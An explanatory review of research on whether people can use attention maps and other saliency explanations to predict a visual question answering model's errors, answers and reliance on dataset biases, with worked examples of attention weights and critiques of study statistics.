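# Whether people can judge a visual question answering model's correctness and bias exploitation from attention maps

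## Background: question-answering models, attention maps and what participants are asked to judge

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen table and the question "What color is the banana?", a system might answer "yellow". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task in this open form, with visually impaired users among the people it might serve, and introduced a dataset of more than 760,000 questions for training and testing. Each question had ten human answers, and a system's answer counted as fully correct if at least three of the ten people had given it. Almost nine in ten answers were a single word, which made them easy to score and, as it turned out, easy to guess.

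Early VQA models picked their answer from a fixed list, often the 1,000 most common answers in the training data. Current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text together and produce the answer word by word. Most models of both kinds combine image regions and words through attention, which gives each region or word a numerical weight. An attention map is a picture of those weights. People may read it as a record of where the model looked, and conclude that the answer will be right if the bright area is relevant to the question, or that the model is guessing from its training data if it isn't. Only experiments can show whether people draw such conclusions correctly.

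### From vectors to a heatmap

A model first splits text into words or fragments of words, and an image into either a grid of small patches or boxes that a separate detector draws around objects. It then turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers whose values depend on what the model learned in training.

Attention is the step in which information passes from one piece to another. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the model computes three further vectors from each piece: a query, a key and a value. Take the word "banana". The model multiplies the word's query with the key of each image region, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two vectors point the same way, so it serves as a measure of similarity. The model divides each sum by the square root of the vectors' length, which keeps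 the scores from growing too large, and passes the scores through a function called the softmax:

weight of region j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all regions

Every weight comes out positive, and together the weights sum to one.

Suppose the photograph has four regions (the banana, a bowl, the table top and a window) and the vectors have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Suppose also that the similarities between "banana" and the four regions are 6, 2, 2 and 0. Dividing them by 2 gives 3, 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 20.09, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 26.52. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The model then multiplies each region's value vector by its weight, adds the results, and uses the sum to update the vector for the word "banana". The updated vector carries information about the picture, most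 of it from the banana region.

To make a heatmap, a researcher arranges the four weights to match the positions of their regions, gives high weights a hot colour and low weights a cold one, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The colours can mislead, because plotting software often sets the scale so that the largest weight is always red and the smallest always blue. Weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 then produce one red region and three blue ones, a starker picture than the first, although the model weighted all four regions almost equally. Because the weights must sum to one, there will usually be a hottest region even in a photograph with no banana in it.

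In current vision-language models, the attention weights that sum to one are spread over the text as well as the image. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes its maps by taking the weights that link the last word of the text to the image patches and arranging them in a square grid. It also measures the share of the total weight that falls on the image. This share was low for most of the model's attention units. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used model, a share of 0.24 was enough for a unit to count as attending to the image. A heatmap of the patches alone doesn't show this share, so a viewer can't tell whether the map represents most of the weight or very little of it.

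### Overlays, matrices and gradient-based maps

The picture just described is an overlay: one number per region, laid over the image. But every word has its own query, and so its own set of weights. Put those sets in rows and the result is a matrix of words by regions. With invented numbers for two further words, the example looks like this:

| Word | Banana | Bowl | Table top | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
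| "what" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "color" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "banana" | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average of the three | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The bottom row is one possible overlay. It still singles out the banana, but it no longer shows which word the model linked to which object. Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) built *VisQA*, an inspection tool for specialists that displays the full matrix. For the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" a user can find the cell where the word "shorts" meets the box that the object detector labelled "shorts", and see that the weight there is high. The full matrix takes effort to read, because a question of ten words and a picture with 36 detected objects make 360 cells.

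Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared models' attention maps with where people look in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They gave people a blurred image and a question and recorded which parts of the image each person sharpened to find the answer. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of image locations and 0 means no relation, people's maps agreed with one another at 0.62, and the best model's maps agreed with people's at 0.26. According to Das and colleagues, attention in these models is an intermediate variable that training shapes only so far as it helps the answer, so it is luck that some of the maps make sense to people.

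Grad-CAM maps look much like attention overlays but come from a different calculation. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the method for convolutional networks, which process images in layers that produce "feature maps", coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. The researcher first chooses an answer, such as "yellow". The method then computes the gradient of that answer's score, meaning how much the score would rise or fall with a small change in each cell of each feature map. It averages the gradient over each feature map's cells to give that map one importance weight. It then adds up the feature maps in proportion to these weights and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions that favour the answer remain.

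The map therefore depends on the answer someone asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a fire hydrant and the question of its colour. For "red" the map lit up the red lower part of the hydrant, for "yellow" the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" the whole thing. An attention map involves no such choice of answer, because the weights arise on the way to the answer and simply get recorded. Researchers use "saliency map" as the general term for any heatmap meant to show which parts of an image affected a model's output, which covers both sorts and others besides. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several by what a single cell's value measures. With attention it is how much information the model routed from that place; with occlusion, a method that covers one patch at a time and re-runs the model, it is whether the answer needed that patch. (Whether any of these numbers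 reflect what really determined the answer is a matter of dispute, and of measurement.)

### One model, many maps

Real models repeat this attention computation many times. They stack layers, each working on the vectors that the previous one has updated, and each layer has several attention units, or "heads", that run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over different kinds of relation between words. Their original model had eight heads in each attention layer. The small VQA model in VisQA produces 136 attention maps for one question about one image. A model that answers word by word produces a new set of maps for each word of the answer.

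A model produces too many attention maps for a person to look at, so someone has to choose among them or average them. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) recorded the attention weights at every layer and head of three vision-language models with 32, 18 and 28 layers, then averaged over heads and answer words to get one map per layer. This is reasonable, but Kang and colleagues found that averaging can hide useful information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average map looked sparse and noisy and seemed useless for finding the object in question, while particular heads, such as the 24th in layer 14, consistently picked out the right object. Three such heads were enough to locate objects about as well as some models trained specifically to do so.

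*AnswerMap* involved the same choice and tested three versions of attention: the last layer, the layer that performed best in a trial on 200 examples, and "rollout", which chains the weights of successive layers. Experiments with human participants rarely have time for three versions, so participants see one map per image. If it doesn't help them, the result is primarily evidence about that map, because one from another head or layer of the same model might have looked quite different.

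### Dataset bias

A dataset bias is a regularity in training data that lets a model guess answers without the intended reasoning. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question asks for the colour of a banana. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Making the V in VQA Matter* when they tried to repair the 2015 dataset. For each question, they asked crowd workers to pick, from 24 candidates, a similar image with a different answer. The workers reported that this was impossible for 22% of the questions. The banana question was one of the typical cases, because the workers could not find a banana of another colour.

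The original dataset also had cruder regularities. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and seldom asked about things that weren't there. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, and it reached 48% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best model with access to the images.

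Bias exploitation means answering from such a regularity instead of from the content of the image and question. It is different from being wrong. The banana model exploits bias both when it is right about a yellow banana and when it is wrong about a green one. A model that does compute colour from the pixels may well answer "yellow" for a green banana under a warm kitchen lamp, and be wrong without any bias. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, objected to overall accuracy as a measure for this reason, since a correct "red" for a rose may come from reasoning or from a guess. They proposed scoring rare answers separately, because a model that answers "blue" for a blue rose has at least not just given the usual answer.

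Much stronger models still have this problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 vision-language models could count, using 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an impossible number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed above 97% on both. On the altered images, the models gave the normal number for that animal or object in 39.1% of cases, which looks like bias exploitation, and some other wrong number in 11.4%, which looks like plain miscounting. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, so its high score on the ordinary images revealed very little about how it had reached its answers.

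Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the name of the animal in the question with a vaguer word ("animal" for "parrot"), and the bias hardly changed. The models were evidently recognising the parrot in the picture and then giving the number associated with parrots. A model can therefore exploit a bias while still using the image, so a heatmap may not reveal the bias. For example, a bright patch on a banana fits both a model that determines the banana's colour and one that identifies a banana and answers "yellow".

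The most direct way to find out whether an answer came from the image or from bias is to alter the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), for example, uses recoloured everyday objects, including a blue strawberry. Researchers can also vary the wording or remove the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested eleven models on four versions of each question and found that every model did worse on the version whose wording was meant to give away the fewest clues. A correct answer without the image does not prove bias, however. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing tests of this kind without the image, and that some of those successes are luck. The evidence is weaker still for a single unaltered photograph, where researchers have to infer a label, for instance from how common the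 model's answer is in the data.

### Three judgements and their baselines

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, gave participants two tasks. In failure prediction, a person sees an image and a question and says whether the model will answer correctly. In answer prediction, which they called "knowledge prediction", the person says exactly what the model will answer. Jaunet and colleagues gave versions of both tasks to the experts who tried VisQA and added bias judgement, in which the person says whether the model is exploiting a dataset bias.

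Success at one task does not carry over to another. Given a photograph of a yellow banana, a participant who expects the model to answer "yellow" and to be right will do well at the first two tasks, whether the model used the image or relied on bananas usually being yellow. To judge bias, the participant must tell which of these the model did. A participant who equates "biased" with "wrong" will misjudge a biased model that correctly answers "yellow".

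A score means little unless we know what a person could get without any insight. The two baselines for this are random guessing and always giving the most common response. The percentages for the first two tasks below depend on the model and questions that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used.

| Task | Blind guessing | Always the commonest response |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 50% | 58.29% (always "correct") |
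| Answer prediction | 0.1% (1,000 possible answers) | 13.4% (always "no"); 31.43% (the commonest answer to each question) |
| Bias judgement | 50% | the share of the larger group, biased or unbiased |

For failure prediction, the more useful comparison is the second baseline, the score from always answering "correct". A participant who scores 57% does better than chance but worse than this baseline. The baseline rises with the model's accuracy, so it is 90% for a model that is right 90% of the time. In answer prediction, newcomers can't be expected to reach the 31.43% baseline because they don't know which answer the model gives most often to each question. Someone who has watched the model for a while could easily reach it by learning these patterns, without understanding anything about individual images. For bias judgement, Jaunet and colleagues compare their experts with a random performance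 of 50%. This is the right baseline for random guessing, but if two thirds of the examples happened to be biased, a participant who called every example biased would score 67%.

Neither baseline isolates the map's effect, because participants also see the image and the question, and can tell from these that counting a crowd is harder than naming a dog. To measure what the map adds, an experiment needs a control condition in which participants do the same task without the map or with an uninformative one.

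A gain over the control condition can mislead if the only measure is the percentage of correct judgements, because that percentage can rise without any gain in sensitivity. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the model's right answers from its wrong ones, as distinct from a general tendency to say "right". Suppose a participant judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Without a map, she says "right" to 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives her 48 plus 16 correct judgements, or 64%. With a map, every answer looks a little more convincing, so she says "right" to 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and her score rises to 64 plus 12, or 76%.

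Her score is twelve points higher with the map, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is 40 points in both cases, and d′, the usual statistic for sensitivity, which subtracts one rate from the other after converting both to a normal scale, is about 1.1 both times. She is only more ready to say "right" with the map, which raises her score when the model is mostly right. On a set with 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, the same rates would give her 76% without the map and 64% with it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported plain accuracy, as do many others, and a reader cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a participant has learned to spot errors or has merely become more trusting or more suspicious.

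## Controlled experiments: lay people predicting a model's errors and answers

Researchers ran the main controlled experiments on this question between 2017 and 2021, using models that were wrong roughly four times in ten. Much stronger models have since replaced them. According to the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), models from 2015 to 2017 scored between 58% and 64% on the original VQA dataset, while models since 2021 have scored 78% or more on its successor. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had nine models released from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 images, and the recent ones hardly ever overlooked, misnamed or invented an object.

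The scores below therefore describe older models. The experiments are still among the few direct tests of whether attention maps help lay people predict a VQA model's errors and answers. It isn't clear that the maps have improved along with the models, since *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a near-zero correlation between spatial attention and correctness in current open models.

### One question, a hundred images

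Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a 2016 model that computes attention over both the image and the words of the question, then picks one of 1,000 answers. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the model answered 62.2% of the questions in the standard test correctly, compared with 83.3% for people.

The participants were 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each took part only once, because having already seen the model's behaviour would have been an advantage. Each worker saw one of seven questions paired with 100 different images and made one prediction per image, giving 28,000 responses. The questions were about the kind of animal, the time, the people's activity, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of the umbrella. Workers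 practised on the first 50 images and were tested on the last 50.

Some workers did failure prediction. They didn't see the model's answer, since they could then have simply checked it against the picture. Others did answer prediction. For this task the researchers paired questions with random images, so a worker might have to say what colour the model would give for an umbrella in a photograph without one. (Earlier work had found that about 79% of such random pairs make no sense. The model answers them anyway.)

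During practice, some workers were told immediately after each guess whether the model had been right, or what it had answered, and saw a running score. This feedback stopped when the test began. The workers' pay included a bonus that rose with their score.

The researchers combined this with three kinds of explanation: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the model's preferred answer, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Some workers saw an explanation throughout and received feedback during practice. Some saw an explanation only in the test and never received feedback. Others had both explanation and feedback during practice but neither in the test. The control groups saw no explanation, and only some of them received feedback.

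### What people learned from feedback

Untrained workers predicted the model's failures with 62.66% accuracy, about four points better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always saying "correct". Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 points, to about 75.8%. The effect was larger when workers predicted the model's answers, where accuracy was 21.27% for untrained workers and 51.11% for those who had received feedback.

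The answer-prediction result is the more informative of the two. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question ("dog" for the animals, "kitchen" for the rooms) would predict its answer correctly 31.43% of the time. Workers with feedback beat that by almost 20 percentage points, so they must have learned something about how the model's answers varied from image to image, from only 50 examples.

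Workers learned some simple patterns, for example that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image. Asked for the time, it gave answers like "daytime" instead of a clock time, which left workers only a few of the 1,000 possible answers to consider. They also realised that the model was bad at counting exactly and went by the general layout of the scene. One worker thought that the model just picked the brightest colour in the picture, according to a comment in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' appendix.

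Several of these are dataset biases, and the workers evidently picked them up. But they were not asked to judge whether the model was biased, and they could predict its next "no" to a question about rain without making that judgement.

The gain in failure prediction is harder to interpret because the researchers give no comparable baseline for each question. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when asked about animals and 30% of the time when asked about the time of day. Workers who notice how often the model is right could score 80% by always answering "correct" for animals, or 70% by always answering "wrong" for the time of day, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Each worker saw only one question, so this pattern was easy to learn, and it may account for much of the 13-point gain.

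A broader test in the 2017 version shows more clearly how little people could do without training. In it, 88 workers judged 1,000 image-question pairs drawn from about 1,400 common questions. Their accuracy was 59.88%, slightly below the 61.52% they would have scored by always saying "correct", and they said "correct" 75.46% of the time. These figures imply that they said "correct" for about 79% of the model's right answers and about 70% of its wrong ones, a d′ of roughly 0.27. They expected the model to do well and could only slightly tell when it wouldn't. They were especially too optimistic about counting, which models of that period did badly.

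Showing workers more examples at a time during practice didn't help them predict the model's answers on the test. In a variant of the answer-prediction task, some workers practised on groups of 4 to 16 images to which the model had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. They scored 68.7% in practice, compared with 49.3% for workers who practised on single images. But on the test, which used single images, they scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what the images had in common had distracted workers from the details of each one.

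Two researchers also tried a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback. The one who worked on VQA scored 80%, and the other, a computer vision researcher who didn't, scored 60%. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their scores are consistent with the other results, and knowing how such models behave seems to help a lot.

### Maps on top of feedback

Workers who saw an attention map, a Grad-CAM map or confidence bars in addition to feedback did not do significantly better at either task than workers who got feedback alone. Explanations didn't significantly help untrained workers either, and seeing them during practice didn't improve predictions in a test without them. In the 2017 version, workers with explanations were slightly worse at predicting answers.

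When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and see patterns that weren't there. A worker who had seen explanations remarked that the model could look at the right spot and still be wrong.

This null result rules out less than one might expect from 28,000 responses, because the workers were spread over so many conditions. The 2017 version lists 28 workers for the conditions without an explanation and 84 for those with one. Divided over the two tasks and their conditions, that comes to seven workers per task with feedback alone and 14 with feedback and an attention map. The 2018 total of 280 fits the same scheme (28, plus 84 for each of the three arrangements).

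At 50 test images per worker, seven workers make 350 judgements and 14 make 700. Even if every judgement were independent, a difference in accuracy between two groups of this size would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The true margin is wider because some workers are better at the task than others. An effect as large as that of feedback would probably have shown up, but a gain of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

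Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained programs to predict the model's failures, which gives some idea of what the explanations had to offer:

| What the program used | Accuracy in predicting failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "correct") | 58.29% |
| Confidence in the top answer | 60% |
| Confidence in the top five answers | 61.43% |
| Features of the question and the image | 65% |
| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
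| Confidence in all 1,000 answers | 81% |

The confidence bars showed the top five values. A neural network could get almost no useful information from these, so workers who gained nothing from the bars missed very little. The Grad-CAM maps combined with the question, however, predicted failure better than image features did, so the maps probably contained some useful information that the workers failed to extract.

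That isn't necessarily the workers' fault. The programs learned from about 81,000 examples and the workers from 50, and a person won't see a pattern in a heatmap if it takes thousands of examples to find. The researchers report no such program for the attention maps themselves, so this experiment can't settle whether people misread the maps or the maps contained no useful information.

### A gain where the model was wrong

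Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, did find a benefit. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15 and gave each person up to an hour to complete as many failure-prediction trials as possible. After every prediction throughout the session, all participants, including the control group, saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities.

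Participants in the five other groups saw explanations in alternate blocks of five trials. The first group saw an ordinary attention map, and the second could redraw the map. The third saw a map at the level of whole objects. The fourth saw "semantic explanations", which consisted of boxes around the five objects with the most attention, a diagram of how the objects related to each other, and a written explanation. The fifth saw all of these explanations.

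| Explanation | Trials in the group | Trials per person | Seconds per trial, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,124 | 275 | 13 |
| Attention map | 1,826 | 122 | 30 |
| Redrawable attention map | 1,021 | 68 | 53 |
| Boxes, diagram and text | 1,261 | 84 | 43 |
| Object-level map | 1,435 | 96 | 38 |
| All of them | 846 | 56 | 64 |

Over the 10,513 trials, every group with explanations was more accurate overall than the control group. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, gave p < 0.0001 for trials on which the model was wrong and p = 0.061 for trials on which it was right. The gain was significant only when the model was wrong, which is when help would matter most because unnoticed errors cause harm.

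The participants may simply have said "wrong" more often. Their higher overall accuracy is evidence of some real gain in sensitivity, but saying "wrong" more often would also raise accuracy if the model were wrong often enough. Alipour and colleagues did not calculate d′ or a similar measure to separate the two.

The statistics are a bigger problem. A chi-squared test treats 10,513 trials as if 10,513 different people had contributed one each. In fact 90 people contributed about 117 each, and a person who is good at the task, or gullible, is so on trial after trial. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the chi-squared value by roughly

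1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is only 0.02, the divisor is 3.3, and the reported overall result of p = 0.0001 becomes about 0.03. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 6.8 and p rises to about 0.13. The result for wrong answers may have been strong enough to survive such a correction (p < 0.0001 covers everything from just under that value to practically nothing). But a few unusual people in a control group of 15 could produce a difference that looks decisive when one counts trials.

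The groups also spent different amounts of time on each trial. Participants in the control group completed 275 trials in their hour, at 13 seconds each including the feedback, while those with an ordinary attention map completed 122, at about half a minute each. Part of the extra time must have gone into rating the explanations, which participants had to do before making their prediction. People who study an image for longer may well predict better, with or without a map. But the control group got more than twice as much feedback, which should have favoured it. A comparison group given an uninformative map that took just as long to rate would have shown which effect was stronger.

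Participants who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. One would expect this pattern if people call a map helpful when it convinces them that the model will be right. One therefore can't use such ratings to pick out the maps that reveal errors. The group that saw every explanation did no better than the others, and some of its members said afterwards that there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other.

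### Redrawing the map

A participant who sees a bright patch on a dog in an ordinary attention map can't tell whether the answer would change if the patch were elsewhere. The redrawable map, which Alipour and colleagues call "active attention", is meant to address this by letting participants move the patch and see whether the answer changes.

The participant first saw the model's own map, predicted whether the answer would be right, and learned the result. The participant then drew a new map, trying to steer the model to the correct answer if it had been wrong, or to a different answer if it had been right. The program multiplied the new map into the image features, giving the drawn regions more weight and the rest less, and the model answered again. The participant predicted the outcome of this second attempt too.

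People who did this became more confident than the other groups in their predictions from the model's original map, but their average accuracy was lower. They improved substantially at predicting the second answer, but that task was easier because they already knew whether the first answer was right, and the other groups had no comparable result.

Alipour and colleagues suggest that one round of redrawing may be too few, and that participants could change only the model's attention to the image, while the question also affects the answer. Both explanations are plausible. The small number of trials may also have mattered, since these participants had only 68 chances to learn from feedback. The higher confidence is not a benefit, because people who feel surer without being right more often will be less inclined to check.

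Redrawing the attention map might be more useful for judging bias. If the model keeps answering "yellow" wherever its attention is directed, this hints that the answer depends little on the image. Alipour and colleagues asked only about correctness, so there is no evidence on whether participants would have drawn that conclusion.

### Learning what a model is good at

A person might be unable to predict individual errors and still learn which kinds of question a model handles badly. Alipour, Ray and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), using two models and four kinds of question. Both models were best at questions about actions, followed by attributes such as colour, then objects, and worst at counting. Each participant went through 25 blocks of four questions, one of each kind, and after every block ranked how well the model handled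 each kind. Each group had ten people. All the groups saw the model's top answers and their probabilities, and half also saw an attention map.

The researchers measured how well the participants' rankings correlated with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the older model, the final correlation was 0.757 without attention maps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For the newer one, which used the attention mechanism of the language model BERT and information about individual objects, it was 0.611 without maps and 0.921 with them (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸).

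Part of the newer model's gain from maps comes from the low score of its control group. Neither control group saw maps, and the true order was the same for both models, yet the groups' final correlations differed by 0.146, which is three times the gain from maps with the older model and almost half the gain with the newer one. Some of this difference may come from the models, because the newer one was almost equally good at actions and attributes (88.35% and 86.63%), which makes them hard to rank. With ten people in a group, chance could easily account for the rest.

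Even at face value, the finding doesn't show that participants can predict failures. A participant can rank counting last after seeing the model miscount a few times, without knowing which of its next ten counts will be wrong.

Examples may be better than maps for that purpose. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the model's answer to a question about one image and predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly about another. Before predicting, some groups also saw two more of the model's answers. These were answers to unrelated questions, to the same question about other photographs, or to the same question about the original photograph after a program had erased part of it. The researchers chose what to erase using either a record of where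 people look when answering the question or the model's own attention map. In both cases, they erased one region with high attention and one with low attention.

The researchers averaged the accuracy on right and wrong answers, so that nobody could gain by always saying "correct". The last column gives the d′ that follows from their percentages:

| Extra examples | Accuracy when model right | Accuracy when model wrong | Average | d′ |
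|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% | 0.43 |
| Unrelated questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% | 0.69 |
| Photo edited by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% | 0.73 |
| Photo edited by model attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% | 0.56 |
| Other photographs | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% | 0.92 |

Almost any examples helped, even unrelated ones, which agrees with what Chandrasekaran and colleagues found about feedback. But most of them helped people to recognise right answers. Only the edits that followed human attention made people clearly better at spotting wrong ones. The edits that followed the model's own attention were the least useful of all the examples. (The comparison with other photographs is less exact, because the model was right on 64% of that group's test images and only about 53% of the others'.)

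### A benefit from written explanations and maps

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest benefit. Its system answered a question, then wrote a sentence justifying the answer and drew a map of the evidence. Judges had to say whether the answer was correct, on a set where the system was right half the time. They were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% of the time with the sentence and the map. On a similar task about recognising activities in photographs, explanations raised their accuracy from 51.5% to 80.5%.

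Park and colleagues showed judges the correct answer but not the system's answer, so judges could spot errors by comparing the explanation with the correct answer, without understanding how the system works. Suppose the question is whether the water is calm, the correct answer is "no", and the explanation mentions that there are no waves. The judge can infer that the system said "yes" and was therefore wrong. The explanations suited this comparison because the system generated them from its own answer, right or wrong. Outside an experiment, someone who already knows the correct answer has little need for the explanation.

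The map was also unusual because the system computed it after choosing the answer, in a separate step that had learned from explanations written by people. Perhaps for this reason, it agreed better with the regions that people had marked as evidence than did the map the system had used to find the answer (a rank correlation of 0.34 against 0.22). A map like this may be easier to understand because it doesn't show how the system reached its answer.

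The study also has no condition with the map alone. Judges who read sentences from a version of the system without attention scored 61.5%, which is 8.5 points lower than with the sentence and map together. Some of that difference may be due to the sentences, because the version with attention also wrote better ones. Park and colleagues report no significance test for these scores. All their percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 judgements per condition. In that case, the 12.5-point gain over no explanation would be significant, but the 8.5-point difference would not.

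### Where the disagreement could come from

Excluding Park and colleagues, whose judges knew the correct answer, the results are a null one from 2018 and a positive one from 2020 on much the same task. These results may be compatible. If maps improve predictions by eight points when the model is wrong and not at all when it is right, and the model is wrong 42% of the time, the overall gain is a little over three points. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, and their groups were too small to detect a difference of that size.

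The experiments also used different questions. Alipour and colleagues drew 3,969 varied image-question pairs and left out all yes/no and counting questions, because they wanted less obvious answers and more detailed explanations. Maps are probably least useful for the questions they left out. For example, a map that highlights a wet street looks the same whether the model answers that it's raining or that it isn't. Two of the seven questions in the 2018 experiment were yes/no or counting questions. Each worker in that experiment also saw the same question a hundred times, and could do quite well by learning how the model tended to answer it. Such tendencies are harder to discover when every trial has a new question, so a map has more room to help.

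The 2018 and 2020 studies also differed in how long they gave feedback. In the 2018 study, feedback stopped after 50 examples, and workers had to apply their interpretation of the maps to 50 new images without correction. Feedback continued to the end in the 2020 study, so participants who had misread the maps could notice and change their approach.

But the most important difference is probably in what counts as an explanation. The positive result in 2020 pools all five groups that saw explanations. In the semantic group, the boxes, diagram and sentences drew on descriptions that people had written of the same photographs for another dataset. So that group and the group that saw everything received human knowledge about the image along with the model's attention. The reported test doesn't isolate the 15 people who saw only an ordinary attention map, so it is weak evidence for such maps.

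Explanations may be more useful in other tasks. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) describes a game in which a person tries to identify an image with the help of a VQA system's answers. Explanations improved players' results overall, especially explanations the players rated as excellent, but incorrect explanations made results worse. Unlike participants in the prediction experiments, players could ask follow-up questions when an explanation looked odd.

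Later evidence favours the null result for plain attention maps. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) found that standard attention maps didn't improve failure prediction. They also wrote that earlier studies hadn't shown such maps to be very helpful, although Alipour co-wrote the 2021 paper.

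## An experiment on why attention maps mislead: relevant regions taken as a sign of correctness

Ray and colleagues also offered an explanation for the null result. People expect a correct answer when the attention map covers the part of the image they would look at themselves. But a VQA model often attends to the right part of the image and still gets the answer wrong, so people who judge it this way will trust some wrong answers.

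Four groups of workers did failure prediction and earned a bonus for accuracy. One group saw no map, another saw a standard attention map, and the other two saw different versions of a new explanation that the researchers had designed to fix the problem. Five workers judged each item, and each group gave between 2,250 and 3,960 ratings, covering 450 to 792 items.

Workers were right 57.18% of the time without a map and 56.87% of the time with the standard map. This null result is more informative than the one from 2018 because the groups were several times larger. If every rating were independent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of two to three points. The standard map might still have helped a little, but a gain of five points or more is unlikely.

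### Relevance to human attention

To test their explanation, Ray and colleagues needed a record of where people look when they answer the same questions. They used VQA-HAT (short for "human attention"), a dataset that Das and colleagues built in 2016 by having about 800 Mechanical Turk workers sharpen parts of blurred images. It covers 58,475 image-question pairs from the VQA training data and 1,374 from the validation data.

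Das and colleagues tried three versions of the sharpening task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and often stopped too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might uncover two, answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version, workers also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing someone else to answer the question. In the third, they saw the sharp original as well. Das and colleagues then asked new people to answer the questions using the partly sharpened images. The second version worked best, with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the first and 71.2% for the third. Accuracy with the full original image was 80.0%.

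A human map made in this way shows where someone who already knows the correct answer thinks the evidence for it is. It is a good standard for what a viewer would call a relevant region, but it doesn't show how a person would need to use that region to answer correctly.

The relevance of a model's map is its rank correlation with the human map for the same image and question. Das and colleagues computed this by shrinking both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranking the cells of each from most to least attended, and correlating the two rankings. Suppose an image had just four cells, and people ranked them banana, bowl, table top, window, while the model ranked them bowl, banana, table top, window. Two cells differ by one rank each, and the usual formula gives

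1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0² + 0²) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The score depends only on how a map's cells rank, so a map with one intense spot and a map with barely visible differences get the same score if their cells rank in the same order.

Ray and colleagues found an average relevance of 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. A viewer who expects a correct answer whenever the map looks relevant is therefore relying on a cue that is, on average, almost unrelated to correctness. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) and *R³Sieve* (2026) report much the same pattern in newer models.

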